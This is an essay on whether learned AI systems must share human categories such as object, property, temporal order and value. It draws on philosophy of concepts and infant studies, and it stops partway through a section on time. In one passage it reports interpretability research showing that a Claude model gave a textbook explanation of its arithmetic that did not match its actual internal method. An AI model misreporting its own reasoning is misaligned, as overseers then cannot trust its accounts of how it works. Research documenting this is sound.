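# Whether learned systems must share humans' basic conceptual categories

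## What it would mean to share basic categories

People think about the world using a few very general concepts, which philosophers call *categories*. They think of objects, such as tables and dogs, as having properties, such as being brown or being asleep. They think of events as coming before or after one another, and of some outcomes as better than others. Since Aristotle, philosophers have listed these categories and disputed whether the lists describe the world or only human thought about it. Machines that learn from data give the dispute a new form, because nobody writes the categories into them by hand. One can ask whether such a machine must end up with the same categories as people, and what would count as evidence either way.

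Suppose the owner of a household robot tells it to keep a vase intact until the guests have left. Even this simple instruction draws on all four of these general notions. It concerns an object, the vase, and a property of that object, being intact. The word "until" sets up an order in time. If the last guest leaves at ten, breaking the vase at nine would violate the instruction, but breaking it at eleven would not. And the owner gives the instruction only because breaking the vase would be bad, which is a matter of value.

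A robot that had never come across a vase might be able to follow an order not to break one once someone pointed to it. It is harder to say how a robot would interpret the order if it had no concept of an object at all. Such a robot might register shifting patterns of colour and pressure without representing anything as the same item when seen first from the door and then from the sofa. It might still learn to keep those patterns within certain bounds, and so avoid breaking the vase.

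Whether learned systems must share humans' basic categories matters for *value specification*, the task of stating what people care about in a form that developers can train or tell an AI system to pursue. A system that does not divide the world into vases and other things may apply an instruction about vases to something else. For this reason, *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and machines need common concepts before anyone can align their values.

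### Concepts, categories and schemes

A *concept* is a way of sorting or thinking about things that a thinker can apply to new cases. Someone who has the concept "vase" can recognise a vase with an unfamiliar shape and conclude that it will probably hold water. Philosophers don't agree on much beyond this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls concepts "the building blocks of thoughts" and describes three main views of what they are. Some philosophers identify them with mental representations, which are roughly word-like items in the head. Others hold that having the concept "cat" is simply being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. A third group thinks concepts are abstract objects, the meanings that words express.

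Whether a machine has a concept can depend on which account of concepts we accept. If a concept is an ability, then a robot that reliably singles out vases and reasons sensibly about them has the concept, whatever goes on inside it. If a concept is an internal representation, someone has to examine the robot's internal workings to find out whether it has one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess computer that can sensibly be described as thinking it should get its queen out early, even when its programmers know that no part of the program represents such a rule.

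A *category* is a concept so general that most other concepts presuppose it. Nobody in 1900 had the concept "laptop", but a teacher could have explained it as a flat, hinged thing that calculates and stores text, and that you open before you type. That explanation relies on the concepts of object, property and order in time. No similar explanation could give a pupil the concept of an object, because the pupil would already need that concept to understand it, though the pupil might still learn it in some other way. Someone who lacked the concept of an object would have a different sort of picture of the world, rather than the same sort of picture with one thing missing.

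Aristotle listed ten categories, among them substance (a man, a horse), quality (white) and date (yesterday), and he meant them as the highest kinds of entity in the world. Others, most famously Kant, took categories to belong to human understanding. The comparison of people with machines concerns categories in this second sense, the divisions a thinker makes, whether or not they match divisions in reality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Categories* (2004), philosophers over the past century have mostly given up whole systems of categories and argued for single distinctions, because they doubted that any one list could be uniquely true and complete. Value has less historical support as a basic category than object or property. Neither Aristotle's ten categories nor Kant's twelve includes it, and Edmund Husserl placed values under culture, alongside artifacts and social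 entities.

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson claimed that the core of human thought is fixed. In a passage from *Individuals* (1959), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* reproduces, he wrote of categories that "in their most fundamental character, change not at all". He meant the commonplaces of the least refined thinking, not the achievements of science. Because his claim was about human thinking, someone could accept all of it and still wonder whether learned systems must share those categories.

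Categories are the most general part of a *conceptual scheme*, the entire system of categories and concepts through which a thinker describes the world. An *ontology*, in the sense that matters for machines, is narrower. It is the inventory of the kinds of thing in a thinker's or a model's picture of the world. The owner's ontology includes vases and guests. The robot's might include vases and floors but no guests, only obstacles that move and make noise. Such a robot would have trouble with "until the guests have left" even if it shared all the owner's categories, because classifying something in the garden as a moving obstacle doesn't settle whether it is a guest who has left.

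### What a neural network learns

A *learned system* is one whose picture of the world comes from training rather than from a programmer. Most current examples are neural networks, which consist of many simple processing nodes in layers. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, the nodes pass numbers along connections, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance, repeating this over many examples, up to trillions for the biggest models. In a network that processes images, the first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers may combine these into patterns such as faces, without anyone telling the network what to look for. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed, but the numbers that the nodes produce, called *activations*, change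 with each new input. A language model takes in words and produces words, with long lists of activations in between. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares these activations to neural activity in the brain, which is also hard to decode.

If such a network has categories, its activations are the place to look for them. A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something, but not every pattern in the activations qualifies. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) use set theory to explain why in *Xeno-Interpretability*. Let Z be the set of all states that the activations at one stage of the computation, z = (z₁, …, zₘ), can take. Any subset of Z distinguishes the states inside it from those outside. If Z has N members, it has 2ᴺ subsets, or 1,024 when N is ten, and the network uses almost none of them.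 Pierucci and colleagues therefore set two conditions for a representation. Variation in the internal structure must systematically track some regularity across a defined range of contexts, and the structure must take part in the network's computation or output in a reproducible way.

A pattern in the robot's activations meets the first condition if it grows stronger whenever the vase is in view, from any angle and in any light. It meets the second if the robot's arm no longer avoids the vase when an engineer suppresses the pattern. Neither condition requires the pattern to match a human concept. An engineer might locate a pattern, measure it and show how it affects the arm, yet be unable to put into words what it stands for.

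### What "must" could mean

The claim that a learned system must share human categories is ambiguous, and much of the disagreement about it depends on how strongly "must" is meant.

Strictly, the claim that learned systems must share humans' basic categories means that no thinker could lack them. On this view, which is in the tradition of Kant, a system without the category of object would not be thinking about a world at all. A single coherent description of a thinker that manages without that category would refute the claim, but it could not be proved by finding machines that have the category, however many there were.

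"Must" can also have a milder sense, as in "a small shop must keep its costs down". The shop could do otherwise, but it would suffer for it. On this view, any learner that has to make good predictions with limited memory and computation is under pressure to divide the world as people do. AISafety.info, a group that writes introductions to AI safety, presents this idea as the natural abstraction hypothesis. The claim allows for exceptions, since a learner with unusual senses, or with no need to economise, might form different categories.

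The weakest version of the claim is that current systems happen to pick up human categories because they learn from human data. Pierucci and colleagues expect considerable overlap because language models train mostly on material people have produced, and developers then shape them further with human instructions and preferences. They see no equivalent reason to expect that everything useful inside a model will match a human category. Because this overlap would be inherited from people, it would tell us little about a network that had learned only from an electronic nose, an array of gas sensors whose readings are unlike those of any human sense.

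If the strict claim is true, then efficient learners and language models also have the categories, provided that they count as thinkers. But their having the categories would not show that the strict claim is true, so language models are poor evidence for it. A model that plainly works with objects might do so because the category is indispensable to thought, because it is merely efficient, or because the model copied it from us. Distinguishing these explanations requires either an argument that does not depend on examples or a learner that has never had human data.

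Examples of machines with unfamiliar concepts may not settle whether learned systems must share humans' basic categories. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines have different concepts. They picture these as two overlapping sets, but doubt that even the apparent overlap would survive close inspection. They argue that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap, contrary to the view that larger models will close it. Their best-known example is the 37th move that the program AlphaGo made in its second game of Go against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised top players and may have rested on a pattern that no human had noticed. They also cite work in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters.

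These differences, though, seem to involve concepts more like "laptop" than "object". The grandmasters learned the new ideas using the concepts of piece, square, turn and winning, which they already had. People describe the game in these terms, but AlphaZero's own activations may not represent it that way. Humans and a learned system can share basic categories despite many differences of this kind, as long as both have the concepts of object, property, temporal order and value.

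### What "share" could mean

The least demanding test is behaviour. The robot shares the owner's categories if it acts as someone with those categories would, and in particular if it doesn't break the vase. But two systems can agree in every case so far and differ in the next. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. It gave the right answers as long as the wolves stood in snow. Similarly, a robot that had learned to avoid whatever stands on the hall table would seem to be protecting the vase until a guest moved the vase to the windowsill.

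A system can give the same answer as a person, and even the same explanation for it, while using a different method internally. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how a Claude model adds 36 and 59, and found several paths working in parallel. One path approximated the answer, another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the 1.

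Translation is a higher standard. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) considered the proposal that speakers of different languages share a conceptual scheme if what one says can be translated into the other's language. By this standard, the robot and the owner would share a scheme if people could restate whatever the robot registers about the evening in sentences about the vase and the guests, and if the owner's sentences could be translated into the robot's terms.

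A successful translation need not show that two systems share the same categories. W. V. O. Quine, whose argument Rane and colleagues retell, imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or a brief temporal stage of a rabbit, and everything the linguist can observe fits all of these equally well. Similarly, a translation manual could render one of the robot's internal signals as "vase" and never fail in use, even if the signal stood for a momentary stage of a vase and nothing in the robot stood for a thing that lasts. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) raises a related difficulty about communities of mathematicians. A translation between the statements that two communities accept need not carry over their examples, their provisional commitments or their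 ways of investigating. Comparing how the statements relate to one another requires translating those relations too.

The remaining possibility is that sharing categories means sharing internal structure. Rane and colleagues argue that a shared conceptual structure, and not skill with language, should ground the judgement that a person and a machine understand each other. They do not apply this standard consistently, since the concrete goal they set for research, conversation with machines that works as well as conversation between people, is about behaviour. Too strict a demand for the same structure would also rule out shared categories between people. One person thinks of a sweet red apple and another of a tart green one, and they still talk about apples without difficulty. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke allows that the same concept may have different mental representations in different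 individuals. Sharing structure therefore has to mean having parts that play the same roles and stand in the same relations to one another, rather than the same numbers in the same places. Researchers have to decide how close the match must be before they measure it.

Each sense of "must" can go with each sense of "share". For the category of object, the combinations look like this:

| | Same behaviour | Mutual translation | Same internal structure |
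|---|---|---|---|
| **No thinker could do otherwise** | Anything that thinks treats the vase as one lasting thing. | People could restate any thinker's thoughts about the vase in terms of objects, and the reverse. | Any thinker has internal states that stand for objects and relate to one another as in human thought. |
| **Efficiency pushes learners that way** | Learners that must economise tend to treat the vase as one lasting thing. | Their pictures of the world tend to translate into talk of objects, and the reverse. | They tend to form internal states that stand for objects, with human-like relations among them. |
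| **Human data happens to have that effect** | Systems that learn from human data handle or discuss the vase much as people do. | What they register about the vase translates into talk of objects, and the reverse. | They have picked up internal states that stand for objects, with human-like relations among them. |

An hour of talking to a language model can provide evidence that training on human data leads to human-like talk about vases. But no experiment on existing machines could establish that every possible thinker has internal states that stand for objects, because that claim covers thinkers nobody has built. Philosophical arguments mostly concern what a thinker can think about rather than how it is organized internally, so they bear more directly on translation than on structure.

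A system could also share some of the four categories without sharing the others. The robot might develop the ideas of lasting objects and an order of events simply because it has to find its way around a room, but learn only from human text that a broken vase is worse than a whole one.

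## Objects and properties

An *object*, as the term is used here, is something a thinker can count and re-identify, that is, recognise later as the same thing it met before. A *property* is something that several objects can have in common. Two blue vases on a shelf are two objects that share the property of being blue. A robot that keeps meeting the same vase as it moves around a house might seem bound to think of the vase as an object.

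The word "same" is ambiguous in a way that affects everything below. Bayne (2005), in *Strawson and the "Space" of Sound*, illustrates this with the string "bacad", whose second and fourth characters are the same letter but two separate marks. Philosophers call them qualitatively the same and numerically different. A robot might notice that the thing on the windowsill looks exactly like the thing that stood on the hall table. To judge that a guest has moved the vase, rather than replaced it with another just like it, the robot needs the idea of numerical sameness.

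Matti Eklund's *Alien Structure and Themes From Analytic Philosophy* reviews three other ways to separate objects from properties, all of which Bertrand Russell proposed in 1911. On the first, objects are in space and time and properties are not. On the second, an object can be wholly in only one place at a time, whereas blueness can be wholly present in every blue vase. Eklund points out that both proposals seem to leave out abstract objects such as numbers. Russell's third proposal uses grammar. Only a *singular term*, such as a name or the phrase "the vase", can refer to an object, but both singular terms ("blueness") and *predicates* ("is blue") can refer to a property. Many arguments for the necessity of objects also start from grammar, and they are only as good as the link between the form of a sentence and the form of what it describes.

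### Kant's route from judgment to substance

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant set out a table of the forms that judgments can take and matched each form with a category. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004), judgments that relate a predicate to a subject, such as "this vase is blue", correspond to the category of "inherence and subsistence". Kant's version of an object is a *substance*, which subsists, and his version of a property is an *attribute*, which inheres in a substance. *Kant's Analytic-Geometric Revolution* (Heftler, 2011) reconstructs the reasoning behind this match, which goes roughly as follows.

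1. To experience an object is to know something about it, and knowing something takes a judgment.
2. The basic judgment about a thing one perceives has the form "This S is P".
3. The senses alone supply nothing with that form. They deliver a stream of passing sensations, and no sensation in the stream is a "this" that has a property.
4. The thinker must therefore combine the sensations so that something answers to the subject of the judgment and something to the predicate.
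5. What answers to the subject is a substance, which lasts while its states change. What answers to the predicate is one of those states.
6. So any world that a thinker can experience is a world of substances with attributes.

Heftler compares the fifth step to a function in algebra, t → f(t). The subject stands for a continuous stretch of time, the predicate for a range of possible states, and the word "is" assigns a state to each moment. If f gives the temperature of the vase, it might be 18 degrees at nine o'clock and 21 degrees at ten. The vase can only have become warmer if the same vase exists at both times, because two unconnected sensations, one cooler and one warmer, would not be a change in anything.

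The main objection is that the form of a judgment may tell us little about the form of what it is about. The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in 1925 that "Socrates is wise" and "Wisdom is instantiated by Socrates" express the same proposition. Socrates is the subject of the first sentence and wisdom the subject of the second, so being the subject cannot be what makes Socrates a substance. One possible reply is that the two sentences differ in meaning. As Eklund notes, someone who thinks there is no such entity as wisdom might accept the first and reject the second. Kant could also reply that a substance is whatever lasts through change, but his argument would then depend on what it takes to experience change rather than on the subject-predicate form of judgment.

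The second premise is also open to doubt. Donald Davidson wrote in *Truth and Predication* (2005) that we need an account of predication to explain the structure of even the simplest thought that language can express. The philosophers Peter Hanks and Scott Soames likewise hold that propositions can be true or false because of acts of predicating something of something. Eklund objects that they draw conclusions about every possible sentence and thought from evidence about the ones people have. Kant's argument has the same limit. It does not show that a robot must represent substances if the robot merely keeps patterns of colour and pressure within certain bounds and never judges that this S is P.

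### Strawson on telling which thing is meant

In *Individuals*, P. F. Strawson, who held that human thought has an unchanging core, began by asking how a hearer can know which particular thing a speaker is talking about. Sometimes the speaker can point to it. If it is elsewhere, the speaker has to describe it, and any description might fit two things. The lecture handout *Transcendental response* (2022) imagines someone who knows Gustav Mahler only by description, as an Austrian composer who wrote the Sixth Symphony, was married to Alma Mahler and died in 1911. Someone elsewhere in the universe, perhaps on Jupiter, might also fit that description. But if the speaker means the composer of the music now playing in this room, the description picks out Mahler even if he has a double on Jupiter.

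From this beginning Strawson argued that people's way of referring to things depends on material bodies.

1. People can refer to absent things only by relating them to something they can point to.
2. The relations that serve for every particular thing are those of space and time, which give each thing a place in a single framework.
3. People move about and stop looking, so they can keep hold of one framework only if they can recognise things and places as numerically the same after a gap. Otherwise each period of observation would have a separate framework of its own.
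4. Events cannot hold the framework together. Two people who hear a series of bangs can refer to the third bang by counting, but most bangs belong to no series that both of them have heard.
5. Material bodies are therefore the basic things to which people refer.

Strawson also argued that events depend on bodies in a way that bodies do not depend on events. Every birth is the birth of an animal, and every animal has had a birth. But we can express the second fact by saying "This animal was born", without mentioning a birth as a second thing, whereas nobody can explain what a birth is without mentioning an animal. According to Bayne, Strawson concluded that one could keep the concept of an animal while giving up the concept of a birth, but not the reverse.

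To find out whether a conceptual scheme different from the one people have could do without bodies, Strawson imagined a creature whose only sense is hearing. Sounds differ in pitch, loudness and timbre, but Strawson held that they have no direction or distance until a listener connects them with touch and movement. The creature therefore has no space in which to place a sound it isn't hearing. If it heard a tune, then silence, then a tune exactly like the first, it would have no reason to say whether the first tune had gone on unheard or a new one had begun.

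Strawson then gave the creature a *master-sound*, a tone that never stops but slowly changes pitch. Suppose the creature hears a tune while the master-sound is low. As the master-sound rises, the tune fades and another replaces it. When the master-sound sinks to its old pitch, the first tune returns. Because the master-sound's pitch serves as a location, the creature can now treat this as going back to the tune it left. If it hears a tune that sounds exactly the same while the master-sound is high, it can treat that as a second tune of the same kind.

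According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strawson thought this might succeed. If it does, a thinker can think in terms of objects, meaning things to count and re-identify, without thinking in terms of material bodies or space, though it would still need something that plays the role of space. The same would presumably be true of a network that learned about the world only from gas sensors.

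*Existence Unperceived*, in the London Review of Books, describes several difficulties that Gareth Evans, a former pupil of Strawson's, raised in a 1980 essay. One was that the creature only needs to tell the master-sound's pitches apart and makes no use of their order from low to high, so it has nothing like a dimension. Evans suggested that the creature could instead learn that sound B always comes between A and C, and so build up a map along a line. If the sounds it hears change but their order does not, the creature has moved. If two sounds swap places in the order, those sounds have moved.

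A more serious difficulty Evans raised is that nothing in the creature's experience distinguishes a single tune that continues unheard from a series of separate tunes of the same kind. The master-sound was meant to supply this distinction between numerical and qualitative sameness. Evans also argued that to make sense of unheard sounds, the creature needs some theory of why it hears what it hears. Our own theory relies on properties such as mass and solidity, which nobody has managed to construct out of sensations. Strawson seems to have conceded this, and he suggested that the creature might treat audible qualities as if they were basic properties of that sort. The sound world therefore doesn't clearly show that a thinker could re-identify things without space.

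The best-known objection to Strawson's approach comes from the philosopher Barry Stroud. The lecture notes *Transcendental Arguments* state the argument he attacked in two premises. The first is that we think of the world as containing things numerically the same as things we perceived earlier. The second is that we could not think this way unless we had criteria for re-identification that are commonly satisfied. Strawson concluded that some objects continue to exist unperceived. Stroud replied in 1968 that this does not follow, because the criteria can be satisfied when the belief they support is false. If a guest replaced a vase with a perfect copy, the owner would apply the usual criteria and wrongly conclude that the original was still there.

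Stroud's objection matters a great deal for refuting a sceptic, but less for comparing humans with other thinkers, which concerns whether a thinker must believe in lasting objects, not whether the belief is true. A greater obstacle to that comparison is that the first premise, like Strawson's claim about the core of thought, is only about people. Strawson himself described a kind of sentence that a thinker without the concept of an object might use.

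### Languages that seem to have no objects

Strawson called sentences like "It is raining" *feature-placing*, because they report that a feature is present without assigning it to an object. He argued that wherever there are true subject-predicate statements, there must also be true feature-placing ones. This dependence holds in only one direction, so it leaves open whether a speaker could manage with feature-placing sentences alone.

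A speaker confined to feature-placing might report a vase by saying "It is vasing in the hall", and two vases by saying "It is vasing here and vasing there". If someone swapped two identical vases while the speaker was out of the room, the speaker would give the same report as before and would have no way to add that each vase had moved. The speaker could therefore describe the scene at any moment, but would struggle to explain the purpose of re-identifying an object.

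W. V. O. Quine showed that much more can be expressed without names or variables. In standard logic, "something is a vase and is broken" becomes ∃x(Vx ∧ Bx), where the variable x stands in for an object. Quine replaced variables with *predicate functors*, operations that make new predicates out of old ones. One functor combines V and B into the predicate V ∩ B, which applies to whatever is both a vase and broken. Another, written E, turns a predicate into a complete sentence, and E(V ∩ B) is true in exactly the same circumstances as the original sentence. "Every vase is broken" becomes ¬E(V ∩ ¬B), with ¬ for "not". With further functors for relations, every sentence of standard predicate logic with no unbound variables has an equivalent. But because the equivalence is so exact, one may suspect that E(V ∩ B) is still about an object that is both a vase and broken.

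Wilfrid Sellars imagined a language, Jumblese, with no separate words for properties or relations. Its speakers describe things by writing their names in different styles and arrangements. They might write a vase's name in slanting letters to say that the vase is broken, or put one name above another to say that the first thing is larger. Peter Sullivan, developing a remark of Ramsey's, described what Eklund calls a *flat* language, in which all words belong to one type and combine in one way. Its sentences are strings such as "αβγ", with no subject or predicate.

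Eklund does not accept all of these as examples of alien languages, although his book *Alien Structure* (2024) defends the idea that there could be such languages. In a handout, *Three Kinds of Alienness* (2024), he defines a language as *alien* relative to another if it has kinds of meaningful expression, or ways of combining them, that the other lacks. By this definition, predicate logic is alien relative to the simpler logic that has only whole sentences and words like "and". A language is alien without qualification if it is alien relative to every familiar language. It is *thoroughly alien* if its sentences consist of unfamiliar kinds of expression instead of familiar ones.

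A feature-placing language fails this test because it takes away names and quantifiers and adds nothing. Eklund sees one way it might still pass. Some philosophers hold that a predicate is by nature incomplete, as "is blue" needs a subject. The "predicates" of a feature-placing language don't need one. If they are therefore not predicates, they may be expressions of an unfamiliar kind, and the language may be thoroughly alien.

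The flat language faces what Eklund calls the *disguise objection*, that a language that seems exotic may be a familiar one in disguise. "Socrates Plato" could mean that Socrates stands in a certain relation to Plato, and "mortal senile wise" could mean that something is mortal, senile and wise. In a review of *Alien Structure*, Mahant (2025) reports that Eklund rejects this argument but accepts its conclusion about cases like these. An unusual grammar is not enough to make a language alien, because its sentences may still express familiar contents. The same is true of Jumblese and of the nounless language in a story by Jorge Luis Borges. Speakers of Borges's language use a verb, "to moon", to report that the moon is rising, but as Eklund observes in *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, verbs are as familiar a category as nouns.

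### Why there might be alien languages all the same

Eklund believes in alien languages mainly because it would be a remarkable coincidence if the few kinds of language that people happen to know were the only possible kinds. This argument from likelihood has some weight, but it leaves open what an alien language would be like.

To go further, Eklund suggests taking a false theory of how our predicates work and asking what it would be true of. The German logician Gottlob Frege held that predicates refer to special entities to which no name can refer. This is probably false of English, since the phrase "what the predicate 'is a horse' refers to" seems to refer to such an entity. But the theory might be true of expressions in some other language, and those expressions would then be somewhat alien. Eklund admits a problem with this example. For any referring expression e in any language, we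 can form the singular term "the referent of e".

He also considers a language in which all the words in a simple sentence do the same job. In English, "Socrates" picks out a man and "is wise" is true *of* him. In the imagined language, each word is instead true *with* the others, and none has priority. The obvious reply is that such sentences predicate a relation, being true with one another. Eklund accepts that we may always find it natural to understand them that way, but asks why our way must be the best. His opponents need more than a paraphrase, because, as Quine's "gavagai" example showed, a translation that works does not settle how the speakers divide things up.

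The same point also raises a converse threat to Eklund's position. Mahant notes that if strange grammar can carry familiar content, familiar grammar might carry strange content. Aliens might utter English sentences and mean something no English speaker has ever thought. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have suggested that AI systems' output may be like that. Finding out would require an account of how sentences get their contents, which Mahant regards as a further project.

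### Richardson's reply

Kevin Richardson, a philosopher at Duke University, denies that there are alien languages in Eklund's sense. *How to Speak an Alien Language* (Richardson 2026) starts from a procedure called *piggybacking*. Suppose angels use the word "flurg" for something that is neither an object nor a property. We introduce our own word, F, and stipulate that it refers to whatever the angels refer to by "flurg", if they refer to anything. People often do this, as when a detective uses the name "Pete the Robber" for whoever robbed the grocery store.

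Eklund anticipated this move, and he allows that F might represent what the angels represent, but in a different way. One true sentence can reflect the structure of a fact better than another. For example, "There are no dinosaurs" and "The number of dinosaurs is zero" seem to be true for the same reason, but the second suggests that numbers are objects. Similarly, the angels' word might show the structure of what it stands for, while our F might be only a label.

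Richardson answers that any sign can display a structure if its users read it in the right way. The letter A looks like an unstructured label beside the sentence "Socrates is wise". But we could take its crossbar to stand for Socrates, the upside-down V for being wise, and the fact that they are joined for Socrates' being wise. What makes this work is a *structure-preserving map*, or homomorphism. If a and b are parts of the letter, ∗ joins parts of the letter, and ∘ joins words into a sentence, then the map h must satisfy

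h(a ∗ b) = h(a) ∘ h(b).

Joining the parts and then translating gives the same result as translating the parts and then joining them. Richardson proposes the letters CO for an angelic sign made of a dot inside a circle. One can stretch an inked dot into a C and an inked circle into an O without tearing either.

This counts against the idea that some marks are better than others in themselves, but it shows little more. The equation alone is a weak condition, because a map that sent every expression to the same sign would satisfy it, provided that joining the sign to itself gave the sign again. Such a map would preserve nothing of interest. In the letter example, we also know what the parts stand for and how they combine, because Richardson has told us in terms of object and property, but we don't know this about the angels' sign.

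Richardson sees this difficulty when he turns from marks to logical form. He says he cannot construct a map in the alien case because he would have to describe the alien structure in his own terms. So he stipulates that F has a logical form that preserves whatever matters in the form of the angels' word. He grants that people may be unable to carry out such a stipulation in practice, and claims only that nothing makes it impossible in principle. This will not persuade someone who doubts that people can acquire a way of representing by declaring that they have it.

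He does think Eklund was right that a human who piggybacks on the angels' language would lack a kind of understanding. Philosophers disagree about what it is to understand an utterance. On one view, it is to know or perceive that the utterance means such-and-such, and humans could do that with "flurg" because they know roughly what the word is supposed to refer to. On another view, someone who hears "The cat is on the mat" understands it more directly, by simply entertaining the thought, or believing, that the cat is on the mat. Humans may be unable to do this with the angels' sentences.

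Richardson therefore proposes a new definition, on which a language is alien if directly understanding the whole language requires cognitive resources that people do not use, or use in a fundamentally different way, when they directly understand human languages. Feature-placing languages might then count as alien, because speaking only in predicates may stretch the human ability to predicate beyond its normal use. A language that speakers could understand only by forming mental images would also be alien, if people can understand human languages without them.

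The proposal shifts the question from words to the minds that use them, which is where people and learned systems have to be compared. It also assumes that each language fixes the resources needed to understand it directly, which Richardson concedes is open to dispute. A system that handled English fluently by quite unhuman means would challenge this assumption. Either the system would not directly understand English, or English would not require the resources that humans bring to it.

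In *The Limits of Predication*, Colin McGinn sets out the opposite view to Eklund's, that every conceptual scheme predicates because there is nothing else for a scheme to do. Any fact, it seems, consists in something having some property, so to represent a fact is to pick something out and ascribe a property to it. We may be ignorant of many properties, but whatever we don't know about is still a property. McGinn does not think "It's cold" is a serious counterexample, since being cold is a property and there are cold things around when the sentence is true.

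But McGinn then doubts the view he has just called compelling. Human language evolved recently, in one species, and it would be surprising if its basic form fitted every part of reality. In physics, a field has a strength at each point in space, but there seems to be no object that has the strength. McGinn ends undecided between sharing the logician's confidence in the view and suspecting that this confidence shows a lack of imagination. The argument for universal predication is easier to defend when "property" is defined very broadly. If anything one can say about something counts as ascribing a property, then every scheme uses predication, but it does not follow that every scheme contains things a thinker can count and re-identify. A field has properties in this broad sense, but describing it does not require following the same piece of field from one place to another.

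### Infants, sand and candles

Psychologists have compared people of different ages and native languages to find out where the category of object recurs. One hypothesis they could test came from Quine, who suggested in *Word and Object* (1960) that small children at first use "mama", "apple" and "water" alike, to report that there is more of something around. On his account, they begin to think of separate apples only when they master the grammar of "an apple" and "two apples". If he was right, we all start with something close to a feature-placing scheme.

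Experiments with infants count against this. Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke (1983) showed four-month-olds a rod that moved back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters removed the block and showed them either a complete rod or two short rods with a gap between them. The infants looked longer at the two short rods. Infants usually look longer at what is new to them, so they had apparently taken the visible ends for parts of one object. When the rod stayed still behind the block, they showed no such preference. Spelke concluded that infants expect an object to be cohesive, meaning that its parts stay connected as it moves.

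Infants also seem to expect objects to persist out of sight. Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman (1985) accustomed five-month-olds to a screen that swung through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. They then placed a box in its path. In one event, the screen hid the box as it rose and stopped where the box should have blocked it. In the other, it swung all the way over, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the second event, although they were already used to that movement. In a later study, Spelke and colleagues (1995) showed four-month-olds an object going behind one screen and another just like it coming out from behind a second screen, with nothing crossing the gap between them. The infants' looking times suggested that they thought there were two objects. Infants thus seem to distinguish numerical from qualitative sameness months before they can talk.

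Infants seem to treat an object first as something that follows a path, and to rely less on its properties. Fei Xu and Susan Carey (1996) showed infants a toy duck that came out from one side of a screen and went back, then a toy truck that did the same on the other side. When the screen dropped to reveal only one toy, twelve-month-olds looked longer, as if they had expected two. Ten-month-olds did not, unless they had earlier seen both toys at once. At ten months, then, infants could count things by where they had been but did not reliably use the difference between a duck and a truck. Teresa Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998) found that younger infants could use such differences in simpler tasks, so the exact age matters less than the fact that infants find properties harder to use than location.

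The expectation of cohesion also limits what infants count. Gavin Huntley-Fenner, Carey and Andrea Solimando (2002) compared piles of sand with solid objects made to look like piles of sand. Eight-month-olds kept track of whether one or two of the solid objects were behind a screen, but failed to do so when the experimenters poured real sand.

Looking times are indirect evidence. Some psychologists attribute the longer looks to simpler reactions to what is familiar or novel in a display, and an infant might track a moving rod without having a concept it could use in thought. Even if the usual interpretation is right, human infants inherit much the same visual system, so the studies test only one kind of learner. The results would show that people form the category of object without help from grammar, but not that a learner with a different inheritance would form it.

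Comparisons between languages test whether grammar changes the category later on. English separates nouns for things ("two vases") from nouns for stuff ("some sand"). Japanese nouns do not divide this way, and speakers add a special word, a *classifier*, to count things. Mutsumi Imai and Dedre Gentner (1997) tested speakers of both languages in four age groups, from children who had just turned two to adults. An experimenter gave a made-up name to an item and asked which of two others had the same name. One matched the item in shape but not material, and the other matched it in material but not shape.

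For complex objects such as a lemon squeezer, both American and Japanese speakers went by shape, even at age two. For simple lumps, such as a kidney-shaped piece of wax, Americans tended to go by shape, while Japanese children showed no clear preference. For substances such as sand arranged in a figure, Japanese speakers went by material, while American children were less consistent. Both groups therefore distinguished objects from substances before they could have learned to do so from most of the relevant grammar, but when they treated a lump as an object varied with their language.

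John Lucy found a larger difference between speakers of English and speakers of Yucatec Maya, a language of Mexico in which nearly all nouns behave roughly like "sand". To mention one candle, a Yucatec speaker says something like "one long thin wax". Lucy asked people whether, for example, a small cardboard box was more like a plastic box or a piece of cardboard. In results he and Suzanne Gaskins published in 2001, adult English speakers chose the item of the same material 23 per cent of the time and adult Yucatec speakers 61 per cent. Among seven-year-olds the figure was 12 per cent in both groups. Among nine-year-olds it was 18 per cent for English speakers and 42 per cent for Yucatec speakers.

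The children's results suggest that language, or some other difference between the two ways of life, affects which resemblances people find important, and that this effect appears fairly late. They do not suggest that Yucatec speakers lack the concepts of object and property. To group the box with the piece of cardboard, a person has to treat each as a separate item and notice a property they share, and material is a property just as shape is.

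## Order in time

Someone who judges that the vase on the windowsill is the one that was on the hall table earlier must have some idea of "earlier". It is less clear how much of the human idea of time they need, because "time" covers at least four things.

*Succession* means that states follow one another. A burning candle and a computer running a program both go through successive states, but the candle does not represent this succession and the computer need not. The psychologist William James warned in 1890 that having a series of feelings is not the same as feeling that they form a series. *Temporal order* requires a thinker to represent one event as coming before another. *Tense* is the division into past, present and future. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart pointed out in 1908 that an event's tense changes but its order relative to other events does not. If the guests leave after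 dinner, their leaving always comes after dinner, but it is first future, then present, then past. *Clock time* assigns numbers to moments and durations, as when we say that dinner lasted two hours.

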